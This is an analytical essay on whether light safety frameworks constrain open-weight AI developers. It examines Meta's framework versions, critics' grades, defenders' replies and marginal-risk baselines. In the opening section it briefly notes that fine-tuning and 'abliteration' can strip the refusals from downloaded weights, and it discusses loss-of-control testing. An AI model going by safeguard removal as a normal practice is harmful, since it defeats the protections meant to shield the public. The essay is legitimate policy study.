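# Defenses of Light Safety Frameworks for Open-Weight AI Developers

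## Open-weight models, their safety frameworks and the dispute

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Nvidia and the leading Chinese laboratories release models this way, while the makers of ChatGPT and Claude keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Several developers of both kinds publish a safety framework, a document in which the company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some of these frameworks are light, meaning they set high thresholds (the levels of capability or risk at which the developer must act), impose few fixed duties and leave the developer wide discretion. Critics say a light framework would not change any release its developer wants to make.

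The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to the best American systems at a fraction of their cost, and that the Trump administration considered sanctions in response. An October news report, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), puts open models only a few months behind closed ones, which hold all of the top eight places on one widely used leaderboard.

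### What it means to publish the weights

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them, and they determine how it responds to any input. Producing them is the expensive part of building the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking its maker, and can change how it behaves by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning). The term "open source" usually overstates what the public gets. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers share the weights and withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

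Developers cannot take back a released model, because people copy the file within hours and pass it on, and those copies remain even if the developer deletes the original. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. A license can forbid certain uses, but developers have little means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although Meta's license prohibited it. In Nvidia's open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organizations that support open release grant that released weights pass beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

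The loss of control matters because most of the protections around a closed model are outside the model itself. When someone sends a request to a hosted service, an automated filter on the company's servers can screen it before the model responds. The model may then refuse, because its training included examples of refusing, and a second filter can check any answer it gives. The company can also link the exchange to an account, close that account, and later replace the model for every user at once. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, screens requests in this way for signs of hacking or biological weapons work.

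Only the trained refusal remains on a downloaded copy, because the filters and accounts are separate systems on the company's machines. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on. The user can also change the weights that the refusal depends on. Özcan and colleagues describe fine-tuning that removes the refusal with little money or effort, and they add that users with no bad intent can weaken it by accident, in ways that standard tests often miss. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) explains another method, "abliteration", in which the user edits the weights so that the model refuses less and otherwise works much as before.

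An open-weight developer that finds a dangerous capability has fewer ways to respond than a closed developer. It can remove or weaken the capability before release, offer the model only through a controlled service, or withhold the model. Any safeguard it adds after releasing the weights depends on the user's cooperation.

### Where safety frameworks come from

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea of a published framework in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. Four more companies have joined since. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists nine parts that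 recur among them.

| Part | What the developer sets out | How many of the twelve include it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 |
| Weight security | Measures against theft of the weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards in the model or on access to it | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards | 9 |
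| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | How its tests avoid underestimating the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When it tests, and how often | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees compliance, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the document | 12 |

Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks contain all nine parts in METR's table. Nvidia's contains five and lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, full elicitation and a testing schedule. The table doesn't show how demanding each part is, so a framework can have all nine and still be light if the company sets its thresholds too high for models to reach or alone decides whether a model has crossed them. Meta's thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, are the obvious case to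 examine.

Two of the nine parts also fit open release badly. Weight security protects the model file from theft, which serves no purpose once the developer has released the file to everyone. Deployment mitigations lose much of their force then, because the developer cannot limit access after people download the model.

Laws are beginning to require safety frameworks, which had been voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. In the passages that METR reproduces, both texts let companies set their own thresholds or tiers, and a light framework could satisfy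 them.

### Which open-weight developers publish one

Nine developers matter most to the dispute as of late 2026. The table's last column is based on METR's December 2025 list, so it would omit any framework first published in 2026.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight models | Framework on METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Llama, Muse Glimmer | Yes |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Yes |
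| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | No |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi | No |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | No |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | No |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo | No |

The membership of this group changes. OpenAI is mainly a closed developer. Meta turned to a closed model, Spark, in late 2025, then returned to open release on August 10, 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Alibaba has moved the other way, releasing its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

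METR's list is not exhaustive, either. Its March 2025 edition noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents after Seoul. The absence of the other six developers is still informative, because other evidence also suggests that they lack comparable frameworks. When Özcan and colleagues looked in July 2025, Mistral offered a scheme for moderating inputs but no further testing of capabilities, though it had reportedly committed to the European Code of Practice.

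For the Chinese companies, the best later evidence is a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that the firm reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers by September 15, 2026. The nine developers included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but not Xiaomi. The firm could find published safety results for only 31 of the models, nine of which had results at or before launch. It counted test results, not safety frameworks, and acknowledged that companies may test privately.

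The companies describe their safety work in general terms. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says that throughout development it carries out safety assessments and red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. Alibaba lists principles such as reliability, privacy and human oversight. Mint does not report that any of them ties a particular test result to a particular consequence, which is the least that a safety framework does.

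China also has a national document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Alibaba was among its many contributors (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*), but it is not binding. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a model's risk according to its capabilities. Six of the nine developers may therefore have no framework to criticize as light. The criticism applies directly to the three American companies, especially Meta, which has both a full framework and a declared policy of releasing capable models openly.

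### The charge and the replies

Critics argue that these frameworks describe a developer's decisions without constraining them, because no one outside the company can overrule it. The developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the document whenever it likes. If the thresholds are far above the capabilities of anything it is about to release, no test result will trigger them. If a model does come close, the company can decide that its safeguards are enough, even though users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that existing frameworks remain voluntary, that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow them or whether they work, and that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The criticism could hold even if every open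 model so far has been harmless.

Defenders make five replies, and often several at once.

- Outside scrutiny: open weights let people whom the developer neither chooses nor pays test the model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that openness makes AI more secure because outside researchers can inspect models and find their weaknesses, as The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’* reported.
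- Security research: attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run and adapt themselves. The signatories of the July letter make this argument.
- Spreading power: the gravest danger is that a few companies or governments come to control the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, built his essay of August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, around this idea. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who has no model to sell, calls the prevention of concentrated power the clearest argument for open models.
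- Marginal risk: a release should answer only for the risk that it adds to what people could already do with the tools at hand, the baseline. Huang came close to saying so in July, when he urged Anthropic to offer its restricted cybersecurity model Claude Mythos as a service on the ground that "open models are available anyhow", a remark that Franco, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI*, quotes.
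- Entrenchment: heavier rules would suit the largest closed companies and shut out smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Most of these replies were first made as arguments against something else. The July letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and does not mention company safety frameworks. Using it to defend a light framework requires the further argument that, because openness is valuable, the document governing a release may demand little. A reply might show that a light framework does constrain its developer, or concede that it does not and argue that it should not. A reply might also be true but irrelevant to the charge, since a person can want many open models and still want a strict rule for the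 few that cross a danger threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that increasingly capable open models are harder to control because their developers can neither revoke nor update the weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). He wrote in July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Quartz (2026) reported that he supports mandatory safety testing for all capable systems, open or closed. In September, Anthropic published its own tests of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) judged that the model gives attackers significantly more capability than they had. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only on credible evidence that they can mitigate its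 risks.

### Who stands to gain

Almost everyone in this dispute has a financial stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and Huang has openly said that "Free AI should be great for chips." Cheaper models get used more, which increases demand for hardware. Meta makes its money from advertising, $59.36 billion in a single quarter according to PPC Land, so it can publish weights without giving away its main product. NBC Palm Springs' *Meta just picked a side in a big debate*, a CNN report, observes that a company can also become indispensable to other firms if they build their software on its open model. The other signatories of the July letter include Dell, which sells servers, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted at the time that none of the signatories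 sold access to a closed frontier model.

Anthropic, on the other side, sells access to closed models. Stricter scrutiny of open models would burden its cheapest competitors, and its finding about GLM-5.3 is one company's judgment of a rival's product. OpenAI and Google have the same interest, which makes their conduct harder to interpret. On July 22 Axios described OpenAI as aligned with Anthropic in warning Washington about powerful open models. Within days OpenAI and Google had both signed the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as alone in defending the closed business model on which all three depend. OpenAI and Google may have signed out of conviction, but the letter only makes requests of policymakers and commits its signatories to nothing.

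## What the framework obliges the developer to do

Unlike an open letter, a safety framework is a company's promise about its own conduct. Critics say a light framework contains only promises that never stop the company from releasing a model. Meta's framework is the best test of this criticism because Meta releases models openly and has rewritten the framework once. Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* in February of that year and replaced it in April 2026 with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

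### Five questions about a commitment

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed a way for governments, academics and civil society to judge these frameworks as a whole. Five questions cover most of the narrower issue of whether a commitment binds the developer.

- What triggers it? A duty that starts at a score of 75 percent on a known test is easier to enforce than one that starts when a model seems dangerous.
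- What action follows? "Withhold the model" leaves less room than "consider further safeguards".
- Who decides? The person who judges whether a model has met the trigger may also want the release.
- What evidence must the developer show? If nobody outside sees the test results, nobody outside can tell whether the company kept its promise.
- Can the developer change the text at will? A company that may rewrite a rule the week before a release has not promised much.

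A commitment can be worth having even if it does badly on one of the five questions. For instance, a precise trigger still binds a company that assesses itself honestly, even if the company publishes no evidence. A commitment that does badly on all five only states what the company intends to do.

### Which models the rules cover

The framework's rules apply only once Meta classes a model as "Frontier AI", a term version 1 defined inconsistently. The introduction included models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the glossary included only models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, the framework would not have covered a model that trailed the best closed models by a few months, as most open models do.

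Version 2 closes most of the gap. A model now counts if it is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models, if it is at least as advanced as a model Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, or if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 computing operations. The computing threshold is one of the firmest triggers in either version because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

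### The three risk levels

Both versions list catastrophic outcomes that Meta must prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios that could cause it. It then assesses how much a model would help someone carry out any of these scenarios and assigns the model one of three levels accordingly.

| Level | Version 1.1: trigger | Version 1.1: action | Version 2: trigger | Version 2: action |
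|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives significant uplift toward a scenario but does not enable one | Do not release | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
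| Moderate (in version 2, "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift | Release | Relevant capabilities, but no substantial contribution to any scenario | Deploy |

Version 2 lowers the bar for concern from models that "uniquely enable" a scenario to models that "substantially contribute" to it. In version 1, this meant the scenario would not occur without that particular model. In version 2, the model need only be "a material factor" in the outcome, which covers many more cases. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold.

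Some scenarios also became easier to meet. The first cyber scenario in version 1 was a break-in at a company with fully patched, state-of-the-art defenses. In version 2, the target need only have the security practices typical of its kind, though the break-in must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

The required actions moved the other way, from "Stop" and "Do not release" to phrases that begin with "Develop" and "Deploy". The change is smaller than it looks, because under version 1 Meta could already release a High model after safeguards brought it down to Moderate, and had to halt work on a Critical model only until it found adequate safeguards. Version 2 states the condition for release more strictly. Meta may deploy a High or Critical model only after it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to the lowest level.

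Meta weakened its commitments on development in Version 2. Version 1 required it to pause first and investigate afterward. Version 2 has no such pause, and its table lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which the table doesn't define. The body of the document is stricter, requiring complete risk assessments and validated safeguards before work continues. It is unclear which wording Meta would follow under pressure.

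Version 1 also let Meta lower a model's rating by amending the framework. If a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would look for further barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add the barrier to the framework as a new scenario and reassess the model, which could then drop from Critical to High. Version 2 omits this procedure, though Meta may still remove scenarios and reassess models against the revised text.

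The second half of the Critical trigger keeps the older phrase, where deployment "could uniquely enable" a scenario. The phrase mainly affects whether Meta must restrict its own staff's access and halt further work. It matters less for open release, because any model whose deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario is already rated High, and a High model needs validated safeguards before release.

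In version 2, as in version 1, Meta promises to protect a Critical model's weights against theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The High row has no such qualifier, so the promise is more conditional for the most dangerous models. One reviewer of version 1 on an AI safety forum thought the phrase reduced the commitment to doing whatever suits the company. That complaint is fair for security against theft, but the phrase does not apply to the rule on release, so it is not a general escape clause.

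### The implementation rules

The second half of version 2 covers implementation and is more specific than the table, which reads like a set of adjectives. Anyone who judges the framework by the table alone will underrate it.

The cyber rules are the most exact. Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Meta measures the model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If that chance is below 75 percent in every category of exercise, Meta rates the model moderate or lower without further testing. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model High and will not deploy it before running harder tests. One item in Meta's list reverses this rule by mistake, but the items after it make the rule clear. The harder tests include attacks on networks of several machines with standard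 defenses. Meta would confirm the High rating if, for example, the model completed a whole attack of this kind without setting off an alarm, or produced working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

This is a real trigger, with a number and a consequence. Its weakness is that Meta chooses the exercises, runs the harder tests and can clear the model based on the results. As in version 1, Meta also says it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model.

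Meta's commitments are less definite once a cyber model crosses the threshold. It promises to study how the capability would affect attackers and defenders, to consider offering the model to defenders first, and to test it again with filters, rate limits and identity checks in place. Those protections would not apply to downloaded weights.

Meta sets no comparable capability score for chemical and biological risks. Instead, it compares models with human experts "where possible" and judges whether a model would remove an obstacle that now stops attackers. It does require an acceptable model to refuse or respond safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone make biological weapons, and at least 40 percent of the time under a typical range of attacks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier models.

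The newest risk area is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The first checkpoint is whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Models that can are given harder tests, and Meta offers example thresholds for their behavior, such as a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty. These thresholds are also open to revision.

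Two easily missed clauses in Meta's framework matter most for open weights. When Meta tests safeguards for an open-weight release, it says it will consider adversaries who can change the model's behavior through further training. Before such a release, it says it will also train the model on the dangerous subject to find the most a user could get out of it. If Meta follows these clauses literally, they could stop a release. A High model whose only safeguard is refusal would fail a serious test against someone who retrains it, and Meta would have to remove the capability or withhold the weights.

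The text does not quite state this. Meta promises to "consider" an adversary who retrains the model but sets no pass mark for that test, and the 40 percent figure applies to a "typical" set of attacks that may not include retraining. Still, this is the best evidence in the document that the framework could bind an open release.

### Who decides, and what outsiders see

An unnamed "leadership team" approved releases in version 1. Version 2 names two officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who together assign a model's risk level before safeguards. The text is inconsistent about who approves a release. One passage lets either officer approve it, while another requires the approval of the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director. Either way, one or two executives decide, and outside experts take part only where Meta thinks it appropriate. The board oversees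 "product and regulatory compliance" but has no stated vote on any model.

Meta is also writing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, with protection against retaliation. The reports will ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function and the same two officers, and may well concern those officers' decisions.

Version 2 improves most on evidence. Version 1 offered model cards and research papers but did not specify their contents. Meta now promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed, with its risk assessments, test results, safeguards and reasons for deploying. The report must describe how thoroughly the testers probed the model and what access outside evaluators had, and Meta must explain redactions as far as it safely can. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework, adds that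 these reports will show where its evaluations fell short.

The timing requirement is looser. Meta will publish the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not require publication before release. With a hosted model, a late report does limited damage because the company can still withdraw the model if readers find an error. With open weights, the report is useful as a check only if outsiders can read it before downloads begin. As a partial remedy, Meta must promptly update a report when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. The version of Muse Spark 1.2 that Zuckerberg has promised to open should fall under that clause.

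Meta could change the text at will in 2025 and still can. Version 2 adds a review at least once a year, confirmation by the same two officers, and a public change log with a justification for each change. The same procedure applies whether a change tightens or loosens a rule, and it requires no notice period or outside consent. The log is useful because it records that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", but it gives no reason for that change. Meta announced the new rules and its safety report on Muse Spark on the same day, April 8, so nobody outside the company had time to examine the standard before Meta reported on a model under it.

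### What the critics said, and what version 2 fixed

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, gave version 1 of Meta's framework some credit for admitting that certain models may be too dangerous to release, which conflicts with Meta's public campaign for open models. It objected that the framework covered only deliberate misuse, that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear if another model or a small team of experts could do the same harm, and that a model crossed a threshold only if it had every capability a threat required. It added that nothing in the United States compelled Meta to keep its commitments.

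Version 2 addresses the first of these complaints by adding loss of control. It largely addresses the second by giving "uniquely enable" a smaller role, though it is still unclear which existing tools and models count as the baseline. It partly addresses the complaint about needing every capability, because automating a single step that now holds attackers back is among the harder cyber tests, but Meta's own example of a High result is a complete, undetected attack. Enforcement has changed because of California's Senate Bill 53, but the law holds Meta only to the framework's current text, which Meta writes.

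Forum reviewers were mostly harsher, but one who had expected little found version 1 a meaningfully stronger commitment against deploying dangerous capabilities than Meta seemed likely to make. The same reviewer was puzzled by the line between its High and Critical levels. People can already make biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks proved, so any model that makes the work cheaper enables attacks on budgets that were previously too small. By the reviewer's reasoning, such a model "uniquely enables" those attacks and belongs at Critical, which leaves almost nothing for High to cover. Version 2 mostly resolves this, because the main difference between the two levels is now whether the danger arises during development or at deployment.

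Another reviewer saw a way around the halt on development. A Critical rating depended on whether Meta could mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so the company could propose a narrower deployment and continue development. Version 2 keeps that wording. But an open-weight developer that narrowed its deployment would have to give up open release, which is the change critics want.

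Meta's framework still doesn't address two complaints from forum reviewers. They wanted a special procedure for loosening the rules, and they objected to testing models only with the tools available at the time. The framework still refers to tools "in the current ecosystem", but because released weights can't be recalled, the tools available two years from now matter as much.

### Outside grades

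The latest published grades are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, two months after version 2 appeared. Meta received a C- for its safety framework and a D+ overall (1.32 on a scale that runs to 4.3). Both grades were one step higher than in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), which gave Meta a D+ for its framework and a D overall (1.06) when version 1 was in force. Anthropic had the best framework grade in 2026, a B-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral still had no published framework.

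The reviewers praised Meta's threat modeling but called its treatment of chemical and biological risk inadequate. They also wrote that Meta had backslid on its commitment to pause, gave its board no power over deployment, and left its thresholds undisclosed. The points about the board and the pause match the text. The point about thresholds is too strong, since the implementation rules include several, such as the 75 percent cyber score. It would be fairer to say that Meta offers most of its numbers as examples and reserves the right to change them.

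The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

The nonprofit SaferAI came closer to asking the five questions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterward whether it had kept its word. The twelve scored between 8 and 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best practices from all of them would reach only 52 percent. The study predates version 2, whose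 cyber rules and preparedness reports would presumably earn Meta some credit. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of five company frameworks including Meta's, also argued that the gaps in the frameworks reflect real gaps in the companies' plans.

### Testing whether a defense is relevant

We can test a defense of openness by assuming it is wholly true and asking whether any commitment in the framework becomes more binding as a result. Under the five questions, a commitment becomes more binding if the trigger is clearer, the action is firmer, someone more independent makes the decision, the public sees more evidence, or the text is harder to change.

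Even if outside researchers find flaws in open models that the developer missed, this does not change what the framework requires of Meta. The 75 percent trigger stays the same, the same two officers approve the release, and they may still publish the report after the weights. Outside scrutiny would become part of the framework if Meta promised to let independent testers examine a model before release and to withhold the weights until it had fixed the flaws they found.

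Three names help to keep the possible replies to the charge apart.

- **Denial** holds that the framework does bind. Meta's own announcement is an example: it speaks of "only deploying models when they meet the standards set by our Framework."
- **Justification** concedes that the framework binds little and argues that it should. An example would be: "A strict rule would take more from defenders than from attackers, so the developer should keep its discretion."
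- **Redirection** answers a different question. An example would be: "Open models let thousands of researchers study AI that they could never afford to build."

Each kind of defense needs different evidence. A reader can check a denial against the framework's text and the company's conduct. On the text alone, Meta's denial is partly right, mainly about cyber capabilities. A justification needs an estimate of the downsides of a binding rule for the few dangerous models it would affect, not for open models in general. More evidence cannot make a redirection an adequate defense, because it answers a different question. Pointing out that closed companies also have weak frameworks is a redirection, since it is true but doesn't make any of Meta's commitments firmer.

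A defense's subject does not determine its kind. A defender can turn a redirection into a justification by adding the missing step, such as the claim that a strict release rule would keep researchers from the models they need. The defender then has to prove that claim.

A defender also cannot comfortably deny that the framework is loose while arguing that it should be. Meta tells the public that version 2 is "more rigorous" and that its reports will show how it meets the standards. Anyone who defends Meta by arguing that a release rule should stay loose gives up Meta's own claim.

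## What added risk is measured against

Of the five replies to the critics, the one about marginal risk bears most directly on where a developer should set its thresholds. If a company's new model can explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium, but any university library explains it equally well, attackers gain nothing from the model, so withholding it prevents no attack. Withholding it also deprives researchers, small companies and security teams of a useful tool. The company should therefore hold a model back only if releasing it would add appreciably to the harm people can already do. Thresholds set this way will be high, since a model must outdo everything already available before it reaches them.

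*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument most fully. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. Its 25 authors are academics and staff of organizations that include Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. Several of them had made the same argument in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which called the evidence of such risk "quite limited".

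### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modeling, which computer security experts use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor goes through six steps for each kind of misuse.

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
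3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the existing risk and defenses.
5. Estimate how easily society could defend against the addition, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Studies that skip the middle steps can produce alarming results that give little evidence of added risk. Researchers found that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same information is on the internet. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called an MIT study a cautionary tale because the study didn't compare open models with closed ones or with web search.

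When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six incomplete. They cautioned that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models add risk. Nor does their paper prove that open models are safe, because its main finding is that the research was too limited to settle the question for most kinds of misuse.

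The paper applies its method to two cases, with opposite results. The first is automated searching for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first, and the paper reports no known successful attack that used an open model this way. It judges the marginal risk to be low. The second is fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, but open image models let people with no skill make them of a particular person, some of the models run on a phone, and users easily get around the guardrails. Here the paper finds considerable marginal risk and no good defense. One strength of the method is that it can count against openness.

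The February 2024 conclusion about software flaws depends on two stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Much of the argument over Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is about whether those assumptions still hold.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that the six steps are not a complete guide to release decisions. The steps give no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it, and they cover only risks that people already understand. Meta's framework also lacks a method for weighing risks against benefits. Meta says it considers both but that quantifying benefits is an "imperfect science". A defender who says that withholding a model does more harm than good therefore has to make that comparison themselves.

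### How far the argument supports high thresholds

Developers of closed models also use the idea of marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI companies, most of which sell closed models. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) recommends frameworks especially for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most published biological thresholds depend on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise "compared to other available resources".

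Measuring differences is also more practical. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has the data to estimate the total risk from a model. It is easier to test whether people do better with the model than without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organization GovAI, is mostly critical of one use of marginal risk but accepts that the general approach is sensible for this reason.

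Measuring marginal risk does not determine how high the threshold should be. A marginal-risk rule could forbid any release that raises attackers' chances by even a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone defending a high threshold has to say how much added harm is tolerable and why. They also have to name the baseline, since the same model can add a great deal of risk or almost none depending on what it is compared with.

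### Five possible baselines

Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with older technology, closed models or "other relevant reference points". Five baselines come up most often in the dispute.

| Baseline | What attackers have without the release | Effect on the measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Books, ordinary software and their own skill | Largest, because it includes help that earlier models already give |
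| Search engines | The open web as well | Excludes facts that anyone can look up |
| Existing open models | Every model whose weights are already public, with its refusals removed | Small if the new model resembles earlier ones, and smaller as models accumulate |
| Closed models with safeguards | A hosted service that refuses some requests and can ban users | Depends on how well the safeguards work |
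| Closed models for selected users | Nothing from the strongest models, unless attackers get in | Large if the new model matches a restricted one |

Existing open models are a solid baseline in one respect, because nobody can recall them. If a published model can already do everything the new one can, attackers will still have it next year. For the same reason, the baseline can only rise.

A comparison with a closed model should include that model's safeguards, which may be weaker than they look. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because users also find ways around hosted safeguards. They add that a request to find a software flaw looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender, so a company monitoring its service may not know which requests to block. This is a real argument for openness, because releasing the weights adds little risk if a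 hosted service already stops few attackers.

The fifth baseline shows why comparing capability alone is a mistake. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos only to selected users, so most attackers have never had it. If an open model matched Mythos, the relevant comparison for those attackers would be between the new model and what they could already use. A developer who compared only the open model's test scores with those of Mythos might conclude that the release had added nothing. Huang's remark that "open models are available anyhow" is a good argument for wider access to Mythos only if those open models are about as capable as Mythos.

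### Which baseline Meta uses

Meta's framework measures added risk against several baselines. The clearest is in its "net new" criterion, one of four that an outcome must meet before the framework covers it. An outcome is net new if people cannot currently bring it about, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Rivals' chatbots therefore don't count as existing tools, and releasing more open general-purpose models cannot remove an outcome from the framework under this criterion. Specialized software, including biological design programs, does count, so the baseline can change as it improves.

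Meta then compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', chosen by their capabilities, planned uses and computing needs. It uses this class to anticipate risks and judge which safeguards might apply, and it promises to publish the similar models' test results beside the new model's. As written, the reference class provides context. Meta doesn't say it may release a model because similar ones are just as dangerous, but it doesn't rule out that reasoning.

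The baseline changes again when Meta measures uplift. In its uplift studies, one group attempts a task with the new model and a control group attempts it without. Meta's definition gives the control group textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If those include a strong open model, the new model will show little uplift, even if both are dangerous. So Meta decides which outcomes to worry about by imagining a world without general-purpose AI, but may then judge a particular model against a baseline that includes other strong models.

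Its cyber scenarios are ambiguous on the same point. They describe attacks that cost much less than is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", and the glossary defines Frontier AI as a model that Meta is developing. Taken literally, this definition keeps rivals' models in the baseline, though Meta may have meant to exclude them all. The 75 percent score on hacking exercises doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on what rivals have released.

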